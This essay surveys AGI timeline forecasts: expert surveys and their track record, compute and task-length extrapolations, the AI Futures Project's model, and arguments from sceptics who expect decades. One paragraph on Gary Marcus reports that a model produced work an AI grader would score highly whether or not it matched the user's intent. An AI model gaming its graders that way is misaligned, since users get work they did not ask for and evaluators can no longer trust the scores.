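80,000 Hours points out that the criteria are both too strict and too lenient. The robot requirement could delay the date even if AI were already doing most office work. But the criteria don't require a system to manage a long project or have an original scientific idea, so it could meet them without being able to replace a remote worker. People who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus are also probably more interested in it than most people, and perhaps more inclined to expect it soon.

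Other forecasters have used nearly the same definition, so the groups' forecasts can be compared. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median of 25% for general AI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. Part of the difference is due to timing, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the rest is due to who made them.

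### How accurate have these groups been?

None of the long-range dates can be checked yet. In the many shorter forecasts that can be, researchers and forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on tests and other bounded tasks.

In 2022 the AI Impacts respondents thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until around 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025, although models could arguably do it already. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert predicted that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, in 2030. The median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

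The researchers in the 2023 survey were even further off about research mathematics. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. AI couldn't write such a novel in 2023, so in effect they put the mathematics in the 2040s or later, but AI did it in less than three years.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. If the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the Riemann proof and its human co-author doesn't disqualify it under the terms of the question, AI will have solved one 13 years before the deadline, and the first group's forecasts will score much better than the second's. The lower forecasts won't have been strictly wrong,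 because events with a 30% chance do happen. But under the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 81%.

The panel's newest forecasts had the same problem within weeks. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had published was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That increase was more than 80% of the rise experts had expected by December. METR had tested the model in March, so the public results the forecasters were working from were already out of date.

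Forecasts that are too early get less attention than those that are too late. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks included in all three surveys. They also gave later dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers. In the later respondents' judgment, then, many of the 2016 forecasts were too early.

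### Does an error on benchmarks carry over?

If experts' forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad were five years too late, perhaps AGI will also come at least five years earlier than they think.

That would be reasonable if they had misjudged the general speed of progress. But a definition that requires AI to do every task is met only when AI can do the last one. A panel might expect nine of the ten necessary abilities by 2035 and the tenth, cheap robots with skilful hands, by 2055. If the first nine arrive in 2028, the panel's date for them was seven years too late, but its 2055 date may still be right. The resolved forecasts mostly concern mathematics, programming and exams, where answers are easy to check, so they are weak evidence about surgery.

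The correction makes more sense for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work. Even under that definition, a system has to outperform excellent professionals in every office occupation, including jobs whose results take years to judge, where benchmarks are least informative.

Researchers don't seem to derive their long-range forecasts from their forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for individual tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. So we can't assume that an error in the task forecasts carries over to the HLMI date.

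Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides one direct test of whether people who expect AGI sooner are better at predicting benchmarks. It compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, with the later group slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about how much high scores will change work outside the test.

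## What dates follow from trends in computing and task length?

Some forecasters calculate a date from measured trends instead of polling people. They may estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI and then work out when a developer could afford it. Or they may assume that the length of task models can finish will keep growing at its recent pace. Recent calculations mostly give central estimates between 2027 and 2035, but they all depend on a guess about how much compute, or how long a task, would be enough.

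### How much compute would it take?

The roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second and when computers would do as many. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

A computer as fast as a brain still needs training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the training compute from several "biological anchors":

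- **A human lifetime.** A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10^24 in total.
- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems that ever lived, over roughly a billion years, performed about 10^41.
- **A brain-sized neural network.** Cotra estimated how much data such a network would need from the way data requirements grow in existing networks. The answer depends on how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well, which could be seconds, days or years.
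- **The genome.** This version assumes a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes of information.

The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by a factor of 10^17. Cotra spread her probability across all the anchors, with most of it on the brain-sized network, and projected how chip prices, spending and training methods would change. Her median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she thought AI that was good at programming and research might be enough to transform the economy, and might need less training.

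Developers have since passed the lifetime figure. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 operations, a little over half of it, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are about twenty times the figure. Neither model was human-level, so the methods of the time needed more computation than a human brain does. This rules out the lowest anchor but is little evidence about the higher ones.

In recent years, developers have used about four times as much training compute each year, and better methods have made each operation about three times as effective each year. Together, these multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by about twelve a year. At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold in 11 months, and going from the lifetime estimate to the evolution estimate takes about 16 years. It takes 28 years if only training compute grows.

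Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up research. Epoch AI later did the same in a model called GATE. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but compute and methods improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. The AI Futures Project, which built a competing model, reported both of the later estimates.

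### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, avoids comparisons with the brain. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the wait is:

months = d × log₂(T/H)

H is the present horizon, T is the target length, and d is the number of months per doubling.

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, which would take 3.4 doublings to reach. If the horizon doubles every four months, close to recent estimates, it would reach a working month in spring 2027. If it doubles every 6.8 months, close to the average pace since 2019, it would get there in early 2028.

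| Target | Doublings from March 2026 | Date at 4 months each | Date at 6.8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Working month, 80% | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Working year, 80% | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Working month, 99% | 11.2 | End of 2029 | Mid-2032 |

The 80% rows start from Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 3.1 hours. METR has no measurement at 99%, so the last row assumes that the curve through the other two points keeps its shape, which would make the present 99% horizon about four minutes.

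The dates depend much more on the required reliability than on the starting point. Raising the reliability from 50% to 99% delays the date when the horizon reaches a working month by two and a half to four and a half years. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was 32 hours instead of 16, the dates in the top two rows would move earlier by only one doubling, or four to seven months.

All of these dates depend on a constant pace, but the pace has already changed. METR estimated that task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, less than half the average doubling time since 2019. Anyone who extends the faster trend must assume that the latest change is permanent.

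The calculation also treats METR's test tasks as ordinary work, but an employee's month involves interruptions, vague requests and knowledge that only colleagues have. According to Epoch AI, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, disagree crucially about how well benchmarks represent real progress. Even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend wouldn't show when robots will be able to do housework.

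### The AI Futures model

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The group's model starts from METR's trend and estimates when its pace will change. Growth in compute, staff and data may slow, which would slow the trend, while AI that helps with research would speed it up. The group also thinks each doubling may be easier than the last, because a system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach.

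The model runs many simulations with different values for each uncertain quantity. Data support only some of those values, and the rest are the forecasters' intuitive guesses. It then gives dates for a series of milestones:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so it can run AI research without people.
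- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is further above the best people than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

People disagree most about whether successive doublings of task length get easier. One user of the December 2025 version assumed plain exponential growth and got a forecast of no automated coder until 2042. It is also unclear how long a task an automated coder must be able to do. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the task length he requires, at 80% success, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

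In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form:

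U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

U₀ is the present uplift, t is the time in months, and d is the number of months the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

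Nobody knows the present uplift well. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this range is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. If the true figure is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

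All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people chose the numbers for every method. They tried to choose them without looking at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have been biased, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's answer before choosing his own values.

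### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates in the August forecasts were slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he thought was too confident.

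Since August, the forecasts have applied only if development goes as fast as technically possible. A government that restricted training, or a company that paused it for safety reasons, could delay the milestones without making the forecasts wrong.

The group's medians for AGI are later than those for an automated coder, and they moved in both directions within a year:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
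|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the dates up to January. The April dates are the January dates minus the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported.

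Most of the forecast's delay in 2025 came from changes to the model rather than bad news about the technology. The forecasters decided that, in the years before AI could do all the coding, it would speed up research less than they had assumed. That moved the model's date for full coding automation later by three to five years. Lifland also corrected mistakes in the earlier model and accounted for a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

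The shift in 2026 came more from new evidence. METR released a revised test that showed a faster trend, and new models kept pace with that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release.

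Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data, but their dates for an automated coder were still two years apart in April. AI Futures Project comments suggest that Lifland thinks their biggest difference outside the model's settings is intuition about recent progress in coding agents, which feels to Kokotajlo as if it leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, and feels slower to Lifland.

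Newspapers often misreported these changes. *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group famous, described AI taking over research during 2027. When the group published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Other members had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. Some also implied that the group had once been sure of 2027.

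### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the scenario's speed for each numerical prediction. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI also sped up research much less than predicted, mainly because the initial estimate of this speedup was too high.

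The overall figure is 75% if one averages the individual predictions and 84% if one takes their median, but nearly half of the predictions concern compute, so the authors preferred to average by category. By August they had dropped some old predictions, added new data and put the pace at 70–90%. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered.

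Those dates assume that the real pace relative to the scenario stays the same. In February the authors also calculated dates that account for the slowdown they expected in the growth of compute and staff. The period from full coding automation to superintelligence ran from late 2027 to mid-2029 without the slowdown, and from mid-2028 to mid-2030 with it.

The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, though they published their misses. China merges its AI projects into a single national effort in the scenario, but it had not done so by August, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. The more serious limitation is that all the predictions graded so far come from the early, less dramatic part of the scenario. Accurate predictions about revenue in 2025 don't show that the scenario is right about what happens when AI starts to run its own research.

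### What could slow the trends

Compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. Suppose a company has a data centre of one gigawatt, about the size of Meta's Prometheus, and its chips do 40% more calculation per watt each year. To quadruple its compute every year, it would need about 8 gigawatts after two years, 67 after four and more than 500 after six. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Companies can postpone the problem by linking several sites or training for longer, but only for a few years.

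Chip production imposes a similar limit. For a while, AI developers can buy a growing share of the world's most advanced chips, leaving fewer for phones and ordinary computers. Once they are buying most of these chips, they have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power and chip supplies would probably allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. This estimate supports rapid growth until 2030 but gives little reason to expect the same growth afterwards.

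Text may run short sooner. Epoch estimated that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that would suit a network with 15 trillion weights and a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 operations. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's level, it would reach that size in about 2027 or 2028. Developers can reuse text or generate new data with their models, and generated data works best when a program can check the answers. Lifland expects that accounting properly for data would make his forecast somewhat later, because the AI Futures model assumes that data improve in step with methods.

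Money is the most immediate limit. Capital spending at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is rising by almost 80% in 2026. If that growth continued, the four companies would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. They could afford this only if AI revenue also grew enormously. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extended the trend in AI companies' revenue and found that it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

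Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is that the rapid gains from reinforcement learning at first added little to the cost of training. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total training budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total five and a half times as large if it starts at half. Companies can make the inexpensive increase only once, so a trend measured while they were making it may be too steep. METR's horizon has doubled faster since 2024, the same period in which companies were making that increase.

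### Why the dates have a long tail

These limits make forecasts lopsided. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI will take between one and a trillion times today's effective compute, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range spans twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from late 2026 until late 2030, developers will cover four of them, which gives a one-in-three chance of human-level AI by then.

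If growth then slows to tenfold every four years, the chance of success in any given year falls from about 8% to about 2%. The median arrival date for human-level AI is 2038, with a one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2046. The forecaster considers arrival within the next four years as likely as arrival more than twenty years from now.

Real forecasts have a similar shape, with a long gap between the median and the 90% date. In December 2025 Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His model had put the 90% date in 2062, but he moved it later to allow for mistakes and missing factors. He had reason to be careful, because an earlier version of the model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he later thought his own guess of 2030 was better.

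In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that if progress disappoints, its forecasters may become less certain about when human-level AI will arrive, because the remaining probability spreads over later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly. A forecast that moves three years later could therefore also give a much higher chance that human-level AI takes decades.

### Could efficiency replace spending?

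Better methods might keep progress going after spending levels off. Meta matched its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute, and in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress toward AGI. In February 2026, a year after GPT-4.5's release, the AI Futures Project guessed, with great uncertainty, that no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's. Time horizons still grew quickly during that year.

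A rough calculation suggests that an end to spending growth would delay the dates by a year or two, not by decades. With flat spending, if chips improved by 35% a year and methods still tripled what each operation achieved, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold. If the time horizon follows effective compute, it would double about every seven months instead of every four. That is close to the slower pace in the table, which reaches a one-year horizon at 50% success in early 2030.

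But researchers need compute to find better methods. They test ideas by training models, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could run fewer large tests than they'd planned, and they would already have made the easiest improvements. Efficiency might then improve by much less than threefold a year, unless AI systems became good enough at research to learn more from each experiment.

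## Why do some experts expect decades?

Many researchers doubt the assumption behind forecasts based on trends, which is that more compute and better versions of current methods will eventually supply every ability AI still lacks. Some think today's systems are missing a particular ability that scale won't provide. Others point to the huge range of work in an economy, or to how slowly people take up new technology. One group claims to have proved that no system can learn to behave like a person in any practical amount of time.

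Most of the best-known critics of language models either expect human-level AI within about ten years or give no date.

### LeCun and the missing world model

Yann LeCun thinks an agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, which requires a world model. A driver deciding whether to overtake, for example, imagines where the oncoming car will be in a few seconds. LeCun thinks language models can't make such predictions because they learn from descriptions of the world, which leave out much of how it behaves.

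At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun said the internet's public text comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of visual data a child receives in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He concluded that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, and added that no robot can yet do what a cat can.

Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because most visual data is repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing, while people blind from birth reach normal intelligence with no visual data. Developers also train many models on images and sound.

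Some of LeCun's more specific claims have held up badly. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a vastly more powerful text model would never learn this. Language models could answer such questions by the following year. In talks in 2023, he argued that long answers were bound to go wrong. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

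P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't undo them. Reinforcement learning has since made models much better at checking their work and starting again, so they can solve problems that take far more than 10,000 tokens.

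GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games challenge LeCun more directly. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening, and used both to plan its moves. Such rules are a world model in the ordinary sense, since they predict what an action will do. However, the games have a few exact rules and no randomness. LeCun accepts that language models' methods work on discrete material such as text, but argues that they fail on continuous, noisy data such as video from a kitchen.

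Yann LeCun doesn't say that human-level AI is decades away. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade", though he thought it could take much longer. In February 2026 he said AGI was still years away, and in June he said only that it wouldn't happen next year. He also allowed that better language models might be one path to it, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). By July he was again calling them a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

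Experiments with robots could settle much of this disagreement. If a robot controlled mainly by a language model could tidy a house it had never seen, LeCun's central claim would be wrong. If his company, AMI Labs, taught robots such tasks with far less data than language models need, he would have a strong case. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and plans to work on robotics, industrial control and health care, so it should be able to run a serious test.

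### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet thinks researchers confuse having skills with being able to learn them. Two students may get the same exam score, one by memorising thousands of past questions and the other by understanding a single lesson. The score doesn't show which could cope with a new subject. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

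In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game using software that people had written for that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The first score mostly reflected the programmers' understanding of the game. Chollet argues that a real AGI wouldn't need such help, because ordinary people don't.

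When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score on the standard harness then rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

This was real progress by Chollet's criterion. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called it a "meaningful step change", partly because Astra learned so efficiently, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the foundation didn't accept OpenAI's suggestion that AGI had arrived. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported. The games are closed puzzles with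 fixed rules, whereas the foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill people can learn.

The scoring, which counts moves in the game, also leaves out Astra's reasoning between moves and the enormous amount of training beforehand. An employer would care about all three, and about whether Astra would be as efficient at learning, say, how an unfamiliar office handles complaints.

Chollet's complaint was mainly about making pre-trained models larger. He wrote in the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he saw the field moving toward systems that adapt to new problems as they encounter them. Astra's success therefore doesn't contradict his view of what was needed, but it suggests that the large companies can build it.

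François Chollet's own forecast for AGI was never especially late. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened it from about ten years to about five. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, but he made that remark in 2024, before any of these results.

### Marcus and unreliable systems

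Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they imitate patterns without a firm model of what they describe, and he wanted developers to add explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he was pleased that Astra appeared to use symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called the model a genuine advance. He didn't regard it as proof of AGI, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the new ability was. He expected it to work best where answers are easy to verify and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks.

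Some evidence from November supports him. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. It was also good at producing work that an AI grader would score highly, whether or not that work matched the user's intent. This is one writer's summary of early reactions, most of them negative, but it describes a serious fault in a system that is supposed to work alone.

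Unreliability is a reason to expect human-level AI to take decades only if it persists despite further training. The growth of METR's 80% time horizon suggests that reliability has improved quickly on work that a program can score. There is much less evidence about work with vague instructions, the kind of work that worries Marcus.

Marcus gave no date for AGI in his September post, but he has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI system that had done any of the ten.

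Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair, since very few people have won a Nobel Prize. If Brundage loses because no model has written a great novel, we will learn little about whether AI can do an ordinary job. The Lean proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn may nearly meet the mathematical condition, but the bet requires a system that can convert arbitrary proofs, not just its own.

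### Workers who can't learn on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought models were poor at using computers and couldn't retain what people told them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he said that when he tried to use models on an unusual program he was writing, they kept misinterpreting it because they had learned the typical ways of doing the same thing from the internet.

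His opinion of coding agents improved within months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming largely by hand in November, but had left about 80% of it to agents in December. He didn't give a new date for AGI in that post. Better coding agents address one of his complaints, but they don't solve continual learning, which was another.

Patel (2025) makes the fullest argument about continual learning, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because playing depends on practice that words can't fully capture. Patel thinks users are in the same position when they improve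 a prompt after each failure. An employee, by contrast, becomes valuable by building up context, noticing mistakes and getting slightly better every day.

He therefore thinks large companies have been slow to use AI because it is hard to get humanlike work out of these models, and he disagrees with people who blame cautious managers. In June 2025, his middle estimate was 2032 for AI that could learn any office job on the spot as well as a person.

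In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to build environments that train AI to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People can learn Excel on the job, so a system that learned like a person wouldn't need a separate training environment for each program. If such a system were close, Patel wrote, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". He expected human-level on-the-job learning to arrive in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

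The companies' spending doesn't prove that they expect a long wait. Training a model to use Excel may pay for itself within a year, even if a better learner makes that training unnecessary in three. Training in many environments might also help to produce that learner, much as training on many kinds of text produced a general language model. Astra did well on games whose rules its developers couldn't have trained it on.

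AI also has an advantage over employees because it can be copied. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), replied that once he has worked out how to make an AI system do something, the same instructions work every time and for anyone else who uses them. A company may be happy to spend a month teaching one agent to process invoices if it can then make 10,000 copies. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei suggested that broad training and very long context windows might be enough without continual learning, and that researchers might solve continual learning within a year or two anyway.

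A company could test these claims by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for six months. Both would start with the same documents, and the agent could keep notes. If the employee kept improving while the agent levelled off after a few weeks, Patel would be right that notes aren't enough. If they improved at the same rate, it wouldn't matter much whether the agent's weights had changed.

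### The range of work in an economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the best-known case that human-level AI is decades away. They worked together at Epoch AI, then founded Mechanize in 2025 with their colleague Matthew Barnett.

Experts who expect decades start from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Human vision and movement are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but there has been almost no time for algebraic ability to evolve. People are therefore extremely good at clearing a table and poor at algebra compared with what is possible. A machine can outperform them at algebra with a fairly crude method, but to clear a table as well as they do, it needs a method close to the best that evolution has produced.

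This argument doesn't depend on what today's robots get wrong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns against forecasting from the limits of present systems. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne predicted that computers could take over only work for which programmers could plan every contingency. Later advances disproved that prediction, and the switch to learning from unlabelled data then disproved a newer extrapolation.

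Erdil and Besiroglu also expect major abilities to arrive one after another as training compute grows. Game playing came first, then fluent language, then reasoning. The work done in an economy requires many more abilities, such as staying on track through a year-long project, understanding a busy scene and handling fragile objects. Each may require a large increase in compute, and companies can't keep increasing it at the present rate for long after about 2030.

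This can add up to decades. For example, suppose AI lacks three essential abilities. The first requires 100 times the training compute used in late 2026, and each of the others requires 100 times as much as the one before. If compute grows fourfold a year for four years, then by only 35% a year as spending levels off and chips improve, the first ability arrives in 2030, the second in 2043 and the third in 2058.

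Those dates assume that only compute matters. If better methods also make each operation three times as effective every year, all three abilities arrive by 2033. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far better methods can replace compute. The number of missing abilities also matters, and nobody knows how to count them. Researchers in 2018 might have listed translation, programming and common sense as separate problems, yet a single method produced large gains in all of them.

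In an Epoch podcast from early 2025, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which an AI system wrote. In April 2025, Patel published an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. But later that month, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Erdil hadn't necessarily changed his view, because AI could do all remote work years before it transformed the whole economy.

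Twenty years from April 2025 is April 2045, about a year and a half before the October 2046 threshold for "decades". Erdil must still have thought there was nearly an even chance that automating remote work would take until after that threshold. He considered his view aggressive compared with most people's and mentioned the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks the wait might exceed 100 years.

These forecasts predate GPT-5, the coding agents of 2026 and the mathematical proofs. These successes fit Moravec's paradox, since one would expect machines to overtake people early in advanced mathematics. Erdil and Besiroglu would find it much harder to explain rapid progress in ordinary physical work or in long projects with vague aims.

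### From a working system to a changed society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also say "decades", but they are referring to the effects of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They separate inventing a method from making useful products, early adoption by users, and later changes to organisations and laws in response.

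In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the steps from an AI method to its use. Language models are the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and eventually people might have software tailored to each of them. Each step can take years. A model may pass a test of medical diagnosis, but a hospital also needs a product that works with its records, evidence that the product helps patients, trained staff and a rule about who is responsible for mistakes.

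Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building around the flow of work.

Slow adoption mainly delays AI's effects, because a company can train a more capable model while hospitals are still deciding whether to use the last one. It can also delay some abilities that AI gains through use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, learn from rare events on real roads, and they can't safely collect that experience all at once. Low sales would also leave companies with less money for compute.

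Slow adoption wouldn't make a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) wrong, because HLMI is defined only by what machines can do. A person could expect HLMI in 2035 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that offices, schools and courts will take until 2060 to change. Their argument matters more for definitions that require AI to actually do the work, as OpenAI's charter arguably does.

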